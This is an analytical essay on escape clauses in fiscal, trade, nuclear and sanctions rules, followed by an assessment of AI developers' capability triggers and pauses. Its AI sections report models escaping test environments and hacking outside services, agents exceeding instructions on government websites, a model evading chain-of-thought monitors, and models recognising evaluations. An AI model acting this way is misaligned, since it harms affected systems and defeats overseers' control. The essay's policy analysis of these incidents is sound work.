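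Farmers near Valencia in Spain show that people will punish one another even when they all expect to be accused some day. They have shared river water for centuries, and a court of elected farmers judges anyone who takes too much. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom saw from such systems why monitoring can take little effort. A farmer waiting for a turn at the canal loses water if the neighbour upstream takes too long, and notices at once. In the model, D is large for one particular person, and modest fines keep S and L small. By contrast, a mackerel boat's excess catch harms every other fleet a little, some years later.

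World trade rules also give the injured party a reason to act. A government that wins a case at the World Trade Organization can ask to impose tariffs on the loser if the loser doesn't comply. Since 1995 a ruling has stood unless every member, including the winner, votes to reject it, a stronger version of the EU's reversed vote. Most losing governments changed their policies. But members had to appoint the system's independent appeal judges by consensus, and the United States blocked new appointments. Since December 2019 there have been too few judges to hear an appeal, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing it.

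## Escape clauses and default actions

A default action is what happens if nobody decides anything. For example, a trade ruling has no effect until someone hears the appeal against it, so an appeal that nobody hears blocks the ruling. Defaults also matter for escape clauses. If an exit closes unless officials renew it, they have to defend each extension, but if it stays open until they agree to close it, they can wait. In Lohmann's theory, an exit helps preserve a rule if using it carries a penalty, while critics expect governments to use any exit for convenience.

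### Germany's emergency clause

Since 2009 Germany's constitution has contained a "debt brake" that limits the federal government's structural deficit to 0.35 percent of GDP, but allows more borrowing in a downturn and less in a boom. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, can vote to exceed the limit in a natural disaster or an unusual emergency that the government cannot control and that seriously harms public finances. A majority of all members must agree, and they must adopt a repayment plan.

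The Bundestag used this clause for the pandemic in 2020 and renewed it in 2021 and 2022. In April 2021 it authorized an extra €60 billion of borrowing, which the government turned out not to need. Early in 2022, legislators moved the unused authority to a climate fund and backdated the change to 2021, so that the borrowing would count against a year when the limit was suspended, although the government would spend the money later. With GDP at around €4 trillion, the normal limit allows about €14 billion a year, so the transfer was worth more than four years of ordinary borrowing.

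Opposition legislators from the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) sued, and in November 2023 the judges struck the transfer down. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Second Supplementary Budget Act 2021 is void* (2023) gives three reasons, each sufficient by itself:

- Legislators had not shown how the climate spending would help overcome the pandemic.
- An emergency declaration covers only one year, so the government can't save the borrowing for later ones.
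- Parliament changed the 2021 budget after 2021 had ended.

The judges did not dispute that the pandemic was an emergency, and they gave legislators wide freedom in responding to one. But they held that this freedom shrinks as a crisis goes on. Legislators who keep borrowing under the clause must justify it in increasing detail and address whether their earlier measures worked. In *The Debt Brake as a Means of Intertemporally Safeguarding Freedom*, Waldhoff calls the judgment the court's first authoritative interpretation of the debt brake.

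In December 2023 the Bundestag declared an emergency for that year too, to cover about €45 billion of borrowing that the ruling had put in doubt. The government returned to the limit in 2024. That November Chancellor Olaf Scholz wanted another emergency declaration to pay for support for Ukraine. His finance minister, Christian Lindner, refused, and the coalition collapsed.

The CDU/CSU, which had sued to enforce the debt brake, won the election that followed and in March 2025 joined the Social Democrats and Greens in amending the brake. The amendment exempts defence and some other security spending above 1 percent of GDP, without an upper limit. It also allows a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate projects, €100 billion of which goes to the climate fund that had lost €60 billion in court. The parties passed the amendment in the outgoing Bundestag because their opponents would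 have enough seats in the new one to block a two-thirds majority.

The strict ruling was probably not the main reason the parties changed the rule, though people who think rules fail because they are too rigid can argue that it left no room for spending most parties wanted. By March 2025 European governments doubted that the United States would keep defending them, and rearming will take many years. A one-year emergency clause is poorly suited to such a lasting need, and an open constitutional amendment is arguably more honest than declaring an emergency every year. But the exemption is permanent and the government doesn't have to repay what it borrows under it, so it weakens the debt brake much more than a temporary exit would.

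### Switzerland's repayment rule

Switzerland's debt brake has applied since 2003. Each year it limits ordinary spending to

spending limit = expected revenue × cyclical factor

Under Switzerland's debt brake, the cyclical factor is above 1 when the economy is weak. For 2027 it is 1.007, which allows an ordinary deficit of 653 million francs, according to the Swiss Federal Finance Administration's *Compliance with the debt brake* (2026). Parliament can approve extraordinary spending above the limit if a majority of all members in each chamber agrees. Officials record this spending in a separate account, and the government normally has six years to make up any shortfall.

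Pandemic spending was too large to repay on that schedule. The Swiss government made 30 billion francs available, and Parliament extended the repayment deadline to 2035. Swissinfo reported that the government's proposal also allowed another four years in special circumstances. Since 2023, surpluses in the ordinary budget have counted towards repayment, so the government can reduce the shortfall without planning specific cuts.

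The shortfall fell only from 27.2 billion francs at the end of 2023 to 26.8 billion a year later, according to the Swiss Federal Finance Administration. The ordinary budget contributed 1.3 billion, but new extraordinary spending, net of extraordinary revenue, offset 0.9 billion of that. At that pace repayment would take more than 60 years, while meeting the 2035 deadline requires about 2.4 billion a year. The government had hoped to get 1.3 billion a year from the central bank's profits, but for 2027 it expects only 333 million of those profits to count towards repayment.

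Swiss legislators renegotiated the repayment rule when it became hard to follow. German legislators similarly postponed repayment of their emergency loans until 2028 and spread it over 31 years. The Swiss duty to repay still has some effect, because it commits future surpluses that politicians could otherwise spend.

The Swiss are also using their escape clause less. The 2027 budget is the first in seven years with no planned extraordinary financing, because the government has moved the cost of supporting Ukrainian refugees into the ordinary budget. But Swiss politics may explain this as much as the clause's design does. About 85 percent of voters approved the debt brake in a 2001 referendum, and federal debt was low when the pandemic began.

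### Europe's general and national exits

In March 2020 the European Commission and the Council activated the general escape clause in the EU's budget rules without setting an end date. The clause let all member states depart from their normal limits during a severe downturn. In spring 2021 forecasters expected the EU economy to grow by almost 4.5 percent both that year and the next, but the Commission and the Council extended the clause to the end of 2022. After Russia invaded Ukraine, they extended it again, to the end of 2023.

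The European Fiscal Board's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) concluded that the conditions for using the clause were no longer met in 2022. Deficits fell by more than one percentage point of GDP on average that year, but inflation had temporarily raised tax revenue. In the most indebted countries, spending grew considerably faster than the economy could sustain, even excluding temporary pandemic and energy measures. The Commission could reply that the war had made forecasts unreliable and that energy prices were a serious shock. The Board accepted that the shock was serious but thought governments had spent too much on broad subsidies instead of helping vulnerable households.

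The budget rules applied again from 2024, in revised form. The general escape clause now expires after one year unless the Council extends it.

The reform also included a national escape clause for countries facing exceptional circumstances outside their control. In 2025 the Commission invited governments to use it for defence. A country with an active clause can exceed its spending limit by the amount it adds to defence spending, up to 1.5 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2028. The Council activated the clause for 15 countries in July 2025 and later for Germany.

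France, Italy and Spain had not asked to use the clause by the end of that year. All three have high debts, and the clause permits borrowing but doesn't make it cheaper. They may also have planned smaller increases in defence spending.

Governments don't have to repay this extra borrowing, though they must fit the higher defence spending into their normal budgets after 2028. The borrowing is capped, so a country that borrowed the maximum for four years would add about 6 percent of GDP to its debt, before interest. But like Germany's amendment, this exit serves a need that governments expect to last, so they may well ask for an extension when the exit expires.

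### Extra hours for a nuclear plant

Nuclear regulators allow much shorter exceptions. An American plant's licence limits how long the reactor may run while safety equipment is out of service, and operators must shut it down when the time is up. The NRC, the regulator in the Davis-Besse case, can allow extra time through a notice of enforcement discretion. It reasons that a reactor is safest when shut down or running steadily and that moving between the two carries some risk, so enforcing the limit can add risk without improving safety.

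The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* (2019) sets strict conditions:

- The owner could not reasonably have avoided the problem, and there is no time to amend the licence.
- The owner understands the cause, has a plan to fix it, and takes precautions that offset the added risk.
- A senior regional official approves the request, with agreement from headquarters.
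- The owner submits a written request within two working days of asking by phone, and the NRC publishes its decision.

Requests for more than five days should be rare. The plant must obey the original limit while the NRC considers the request, so the reactor shuts down if the agency doesn't decide in time.

The NRC measures the added risk as

added risk = (accident rate with the equipment out − normal accident rate) × extra time

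As a guideline, the extra time should add no more than 5 in 10 million to the probability of reactor core damage and 5 in 100 million to the probability of a large early release of radiation.

On January 31, 2025, one of the four emergency diesel generators at the Hope Creek plant in New Jersey was out of service for planned maintenance. At 7:35 a.m., operators found an oil problem in a second. If they couldn't restore one of the two within two hours, they had to shut down the reactor by 9:35 p.m. According to the NRC's *Notice of Enforcement Discretion for Hope Creek Generating Station* (2025), the plant's owner, PSEG, called at 8:30 p.m. to ask for 28 more hours. Operators had already begun to reduce power when the NRC agreed at 9:15. The first generator was ready six minutes later, so the plant never used the extra time.

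PSEG had calculated that 28 hours would add 3 in 10 million to the probability of core damage and 3.7 in 100 million to the probability of a large early release. At that rate, the plant would have reached the second guideline after about 38 hours. The formula therefore limits how long an exit can last as well as when the NRC should grant one, although the agency does not treat the guidelines as strict limits.

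PSEG wrote in its request that it had not anticipated the second generator's failure. The NRC's *Hope Creek Generating Station* (2025) later found that the company had missed several signs of water in that generator's oil, beginning on January 23, and the NRC cited PSEG for a violation of low to moderate safety significance. Officials who have 45 minutes to decide must rely heavily on what the applicant tells them, so a later investigation is an important safeguard. When the problem recurred in February, PSEG applied for an emergency licence amendment.

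Plants rarely use this escape clause. The NRC's *NOEDs Issued to Power Reactor Licensees* lists 24 notices from 2015 to 2025. With roughly 95 reactors in operation, that is about one for every 40 years of reactor operation. The NRC issued 20 in 2003 alone. The decline may reflect better planning, but many plants' licences now also let them extend some time limits themselves, based on calculated risk.

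The list marks only two requests since 2000 as denied. Owners usually discuss a problem informally with NRC staff before making a request, and the NRC doesn't need to record anything if they decide not to make one, so the few denials don't necessarily mean that the NRC is lenient.

### Sanctions that return by default

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used a default to make a response harder to block. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. If Iran broke the deal, Russia or China could veto new sanctions, so the negotiators designed a "snapback" that would restore the old ones. UN News (2025) describes the main steps:

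1. A party to the deal notifies the Council of a significant breach.
2. Within 30 days, the Council votes on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief.
3. If the resolution passes, the relief continues. It needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member.
4. If it fails, the old sanctions return automatically.

A permanent member can therefore use its veto to block the relief, but not to preserve it. This goes further than the EU's reversed vote on fines, because a single permanent member can make sure the penalty takes effect.

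The United States tried to use the snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Most Council members said it was no longer a party and had no right to file the complaint that starts the process, and the Council never held the vote. The US government declared that the sanctions were back, but almost no other government agreed. The default was automatic only if members accepted that the country starting the process was entitled to do so.

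Britain, France and Germany were still parties when they started the process on August 28, 2025. They accused Iran of exceeding the deal's limits and restricting inspections. They had offered to extend the deal if Iran cooperated with inspectors, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and negotiated seriously. On September 19, the resolution to continue sanctions relief received four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay by the same margin. The sanctions returned on the evening of September 27, New York time.

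The default changed the outcome. Under the normal procedure, the nine members that opposed relief might have had just enough votes to approve new sanctions, but Russia and China could have vetoed them.

Russia's representative rejected the result, telling the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Russia and China argued that the three European governments had no right to start the process. In their view, the resolution behind the deal expired on October 18, 2025, and ended the sanctions permanently. Most Council members consider the snapback valid.

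Enforcing the sanctions required further decisions that would not take effect by default. The snapback revived a committee to oversee the sanctions and a panel of experts to investigate violations, but the committee works by consensus. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) found that by June 2026 the committee had not met, and Russia and China had apparently blocked all eight proposed experts and an update to the sanctions list. The committee had considered 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze, and these went ahead because its silence counted as consent.

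In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a US proposal to authorize experts to monitor the sanctions. Eleven members voted for it, according to *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (Massoud, 2026). VOA reported that the US government has also accused Russia of breaching the restored resolutions by buying missiles from Iran and supplying it with attack helicopters in January 2026.

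The snapback did affect governments that accepted it. The EU, for example, restored its own sanctions within two days. But it has not brought Iran back into compliance. Britain's ambassador said in September 2026 that Iran had not let inspectors into its nuclear sites since June 2025, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025 and again from February 2026, so it's hard to tell how much the sanctions influenced its behaviour.

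A better design could have extended the default to enforcement. For example, the UN secretary-general's nominees could have joined the expert panel automatically unless the Council voted against them. That would have exposed more violations, but it could not have forced Russia to stop trading with Iran, because even when sanctions apply by default, each government still has to carry them out.

### Which exits lead back to the rule

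| Exit | Who opens it | How long it lasts | Repayment | Outside review | Return to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German emergency clause | Majority of all Bundestag members | One year, renewable | On a schedule that parliament sets | Constitutional Court, if someone sues | In 2024, but parliament amended the rule in 2025 |
| Swiss extraordinary spending | Majority of all members in both chambers | As long as parliament approves the spending | Six years, extended to 2035 for the pandemic | None that can block it | No extraordinary financing need planned for 2027 |
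| EU general clause, 2020–2023 | Commission and Council | No end date at first | None | European Fiscal Board, which can only advise | In 2024, under revised rules |
| EU defence clauses | Council, at a country's request | Until the end of 2028 | None | European Fiscal Board, which can only advise | Not yet due |
| Nuclear notice | NRC, at the owner's request | Usually five days or less | None, but the owner must offset the added risk | NRC, which is independent of the owner | Usually within days |

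A short time limit seems to help most, especially if the escape clause expires by default. Nuclear plants normally return to the rule within days, and German legislators had to justify each new year of emergency borrowing. The EU's general escape clause had no end date at first and remained active after the conditions for using it had passed.

Outside review helps if the reviewer can reject a misuse. Germany's judges cancelled the €60 billion transfer, while the European Fiscal Board could only criticize the extension. A party that invokes its own escape clause and also judges whether the conditions are met faces neither check. This is a concern with AI frameworks that let a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor lacks them.

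The evidence for repayment requirements is weaker, because the Swiss and German parliaments both postponed repayment. Such a requirement may discourage some spending beforehand, but legislators who expect an extension have less reason to limit spending.

The cases also differ in how much was at stake. Returning to the rule after 28 hours is much easier than after a pandemic, however the escape clause is designed. The EU's next severe downturn will provide a fairer comparison, because the general clause now expires after a year. If the time limit matters, the Council should stop using the clause sooner after the economy recovers than it did in 2022. The new default will have made little difference if the Council renews the clause each year with little debate.

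## What AI developers' capability triggers have done so far

AI developers write their own capability triggers, decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and carry out the response themselves. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require them to publish their policies on these triggers, but the main promises came earlier and were voluntary.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

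Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model passed a stated capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply the next level's safeguards. These covered both misuse of the model and theft of its weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to run it.

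Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. This implied a pause if the safeguards fell behind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI. The 2023 version allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe.

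The first lapses were small. The October 2024 entry in Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy lists several places where the company had not followed the letter of its own rules (Anthropic, 2026). For example, it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it had not designed its tests in one area to provide the safety margin the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves some credit for disclosing them. But it also extended the interval between tests to six months, saying this would avoid rushed work.

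### Stronger safeguards without a finding

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. In its announcement of a later version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

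Anthropic therefore applied the safeguards as a precaution, before making a firm determination. They included classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. This early response is better evidence for the policy than a late one would have been, but it wasn't a severe test. The safeguards were ready, and by Anthropic's own account their cost was reasonable, so the company never had to choose between pausing and breaking its commitment.

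Anthropic also narrowed one of the requirements just before having to meet it. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only theft by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for or under pressure from a government. A revision that took effect on May 14, eight days before the release, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called the change minor, and insiders are among the hardest thieves to stop. But Anthropic was poorly placed to revise the standard fairly when it was about to be held to it.

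Ambiguity had a different result at the threshold for AI research, which was a model able to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it would have required an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks from a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which covered some of what an affirmative case would have.

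### Version 3.0

Two weeks later, on February 24, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 made these main changes:

- It removed the language that implied a pause if Anthropic couldn't keep risks acceptably low.
- It moved some promises into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. One was security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model's weights.
- It kept the existing ASL-3 protections as a commitment that doesn't depend on competitors.
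- It replaced the entry-level researcher threshold with a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The affirmative case became a recommendation.
- It added a public roadmap of safety goals, which are not binding, and Risk Reports every three to six months. These assess the overall risk and explain why Anthropic decided to proceed.

Anthropic mainly argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. In 2023 it had hoped that governments would be helping by the time models became this capable, but American politics had since moved towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also cited a finding by RAND, a US research organisation, that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

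Another argument was that the old policy discouraged honesty. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because crossing one could require very costly safeguards or a pause.

The compliance condition shows how these two problems combine. Suppose that pausing costs a developer $1 billion if its rivals pause too and $4 billion if they don't, and that openly breaking its promise costs $2 billion in lost trust. The developer will pause if its rivals do, but not alone. Now suppose the threshold is so ambiguous that a developer that falsely denies crossing it has only a one in four chance of being found out. Denying it would then cost an expected $0.5 billion, which is less than the cost of pausing, so the developer won't pause even if its rivals do.

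Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the 2024 Carnegie primer making the case for if-then commitments, led the work on version 3.0. According to Williams and Freund, he acknowledged that moving away from an implied promise to pause was the biggest change. He defended the change by citing how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken and arguing that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely".

Critics said Anthropic had let people believe its promise to pause was binding and then dropped it. Anthropic could answer that the policy had always contained an exit clause, but it had not corrected the impression that the pause was firm. Some critics also argue the original commitment was stronger than the company now suggests. Anthropic could also have foreseen competition in 2023, since the first version of the policy mentioned a reckless rival.

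Williams and Freund initially opposed the change but came to view it more favourably. They worried that Anthropic would be more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other developers would copy the weaker promise without the added transparency. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, while a report in which a company admits to high risk but justifies deployment anyway would attract much less attention. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one that the company wouldn't follow. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, although it still mostly evaluates its own work.

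Both sides are partly right. Anthropic's change was not an override, because the company did not find that a model had crossed a threshold and then refuse to act. It changed most of the higher levels before its models reached them, which is the right time to revise them. The exception is the AI research threshold, which Anthropic raised just as its models were approaching it.

The episode also suggests that the audience cost was modest. The people who complained had wanted Anthropic to keep its promise, but they could do little beyond trusting it less. Customers and investors had more influence, and a pause would have gone against their interests.

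Anthropic has since made smaller changes. In version 3.1, in April 2026, it clarified the AI research threshold and said it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It already had that freedom under version 3.0, and the new wording did not restore a duty to pause. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In version 3.3, in May, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying the change would better match the threat it was concerned about.

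### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. The current thresholds come from the 2025 version, which covers three kinds of capability.

| | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known weapon | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer |
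| Required at High | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before outside release | The same, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Strong security |
| Critical threshold | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological weapon without human help | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal | Fully automates AI research |
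| Required at Critical | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | The same | The same |

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees their decision. The advisory group is not independently appointed and has no power to act.

The halt at Critical is the strictest promise in the framework, but OpenAI controls when it ends. The table requires a halt only until the company has specified a standard, so writing one would satisfy the table's requirement. Elsewhere the framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, but OpenAI judges whether they do. In the same document, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

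### Clauses about competitors

Both companies allowed themselves to relax their safeguards if a rival was less careful. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened its emergency clause so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then have to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic's default used to be strong future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals had weaker ones. Under version 3.0, the default is weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if others do or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is similar.

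OpenAI's clause is stricter. Before lowering its safeguards, the company must rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and lower them only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI is at 8 when a rival releases a dangerous model at 3. The clause might let OpenAI drop to 4, but not to 3. This limits a race to the bottom, although OpenAI could use the clause again to follow the rival if it dropped further. The clause has no time limit and no outside judge, two of the features that helped bring governments and nuclear plants back to their rules. Neither OpenAI's clause nor Anthropic's has been tested publicly, because Anthropic removed its promise instead of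 invoking its exit clause, and OpenAI did not cite its clause when it explained its decisions in August and September 2026.

### From High to Critical

OpenAI's first uses of the High level resembled Anthropic's early activation. As a precaution, it treated ChatGPT Agent as High for biology and chemistry in July 2025, without definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. It first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, and a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also High in that category.

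Events moved quickly in the summer of 2026:

- In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks.
- On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model, Astra. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.
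- On August 28, it restarted a large training run that it had held back.
- On September 1, it confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and said the model's safeguards were good enough for release.
- On September 3, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, notes that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at Critical, and describes the pause as the company's first in response to safety concerns. However, OpenAI's later account, *Path to Astra* (2026), links the pause to the Hugging Face attack, which was an incident rather than a capability threshold and did not involve Astra. OpenAI had also paused internal use of another model that month after monitoring revealed behaviour its tests had missed, according to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*.

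OpenAI responded to the Critical threshold itself with the narrower pause described in its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). To its credit, OpenAI acted before it was sure of the finding. But the pause covered only activities that did not meet the new controls. By August 18, some training of Astra met those controls and could continue, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

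OpenAI can argue that this satisfied its promise to "halt further development" because it had specified stricter controls, and the promise's exit condition let work that met them continue. A critic can reply that the company wrote the standard only once it needed it. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but in mid-August it was still promising to do so.

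OpenAI reported that the response delayed its research, and it estimated that monitoring increased the computing used for the monitored work by about 20 percent. It also had evidence that the new safeguards helped. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. In another test, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56 percent of the time and Astra never did.

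Other results were less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors check for signs of trouble. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when researchers instructed it to. OpenAI pointed out that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. Still, OpenAI wanted to release the model and was also the one to decide that these risks were acceptable, 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical.

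In the most recent ratings, a model crossed a new threshold without incurring any new duty. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, 2026, and rated both Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Astra also reached High for self-improvement. Under the 2025 framework, that rating requires strong security, which Astra's other ratings already required.

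### The September halt

OpenAI paused training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The evidence indicates that OpenAI decided to pause at the time, rather than because a precommitted trigger required it.

An incident again led OpenAI to pause training. An internal research model got out of a restricted training environment by exploiting a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) described the flaw as a configuration error that gave the model limited internet access. News of the pause came on September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also acted beyond their instructions on US government websites. Condon's *OpenAI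 pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) quoted the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

No published rule required a halt of this breadth. Under the 2025 framework, if OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards aren't working, it will check the information and review whether they are sufficient. The monitoring procedure OpenAI introduced in August came closer, since staff are expected to pause the activity concerned if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That could explain a pause in one training run, but not an eleven-day halt to training across all the most capable models.

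On September 28, during the halt, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing such training. A rule like that might have required the halt, but the paper said OpenAI was still working on a framework for it.

The same day, OpenAI delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorized behaviour. Here too, OpenAI publicly cited a judgment about the model's conduct and did not mention a capability threshold.

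These decisions show that a developer may stop expensive work without a trigger, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do when there was less pressure to slow down. Lawmakers and experts were pressing AI companies to do so, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves called for a slowdown. This made a pause easier to defend and carrying on more embarrassing than usual. A company that halts at its own discretion can also decide when it is confident enough to resume.

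### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It sets alerts below its thresholds, which it calls "critical capability levels", to give itself time to prepare. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an alert for cyber capabilities but not the critical level, and that it was speeding up work on safeguards. Early alerts are a sensible way to deal with a late indicator, but reaching an alert requires much less of Google than reaching the threshold. The February 2025 version of the framework also said that Google's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This made Google's promise conditional from the start, much as version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy later made its stronger safeguards conditional.

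### How many real tests

| Episode | Classification |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's late tests, 2024 | Deadline missed by three days, then redefined |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Fired early |
| Anthropic's security standard, May 2025 | Redefined |
| Google DeepMind's cyber alert, 2025 | Fired early, at a level below the threshold |
| OpenAI's biology safeguards for ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Fired early |
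| Anthropic's AI research threshold, February 2026 | Redefined |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023–2026 | Untested, then withdrawn |
| OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold, August 2026 | Fired early, and held in part |
| OpenAI's September 2026 halt | Not a trigger, but a fresh decision |
| OpenAI's High rating for self-improvement, November 2026 | Held, with nothing new required |
| Both companies' competitor clauses | Untested |

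None of these developers publicly declared that a threshold had been crossed and then openly waived the response. That record is better than Congress's with its automatic cuts, but it is weak evidence of restraint, because a developer that decides whether a threshold has been crossed and can rewrite the threshold seldom needs a waiver. Some early activations were also relatively easy because the safeguards were ready or the alert required only preparation.

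A trigger is put to a demanding test only when a model crosses the threshold, the developer would rather avoid the required response, and the rule can't easily be changed. OpenAI's Critical threshold in August 2026 is the only case that comes close, and even there the company could define the standard that ended the halt. Nobody has yet seen what one of these developers does when a model has clearly crossed a threshold, adequate safeguards are many months away, and its rivals keep going.

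## What carries over to AI capability triggers

AI developers have faced few hard tests of their triggers, so the main evidence on whether those triggers will hold comes from older cases in banking, fisheries and public budgets. Some lessons from those cases apply to AI better than others.

### Measuring capability

AI capability has no agreed unit, unlike a bank's capital, which supervisors measure in dollars, or a fish stock, which scientists measure in tonnes. Developers define their thresholds by comparison with people, such as how much an expert could help a novice, and use tests that only approximate the real danger. In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky describes an ideal test for weapons advice. Researchers would ask ordinary people to make and release a weapon with the model's help, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment,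 so developers mostly use easier tasks, such as questions about biology. If a model fails these tasks, it probably can't do the harder one, but passing them doesn't establish that it is dangerous.

Capability tests become less informative as models approach the threshold. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not determine an upper limit on the model's abilities. Based on other evidence, it thought the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

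Developers also survey their own staff. Anthropic used such a survey in its February 2026 Risk Report to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was too small, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk only because of later evidence, including its own tests.

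Unlike fish being counted by scientists, AI models may change their behavior when they are tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

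A model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives a narrower measure, the share of audits in which readings of the model's internal workings linked its awareness of a test to a substantive choice it made. That share was 43 percent in Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. The critique faults Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about whether this made the model look safer than it is.

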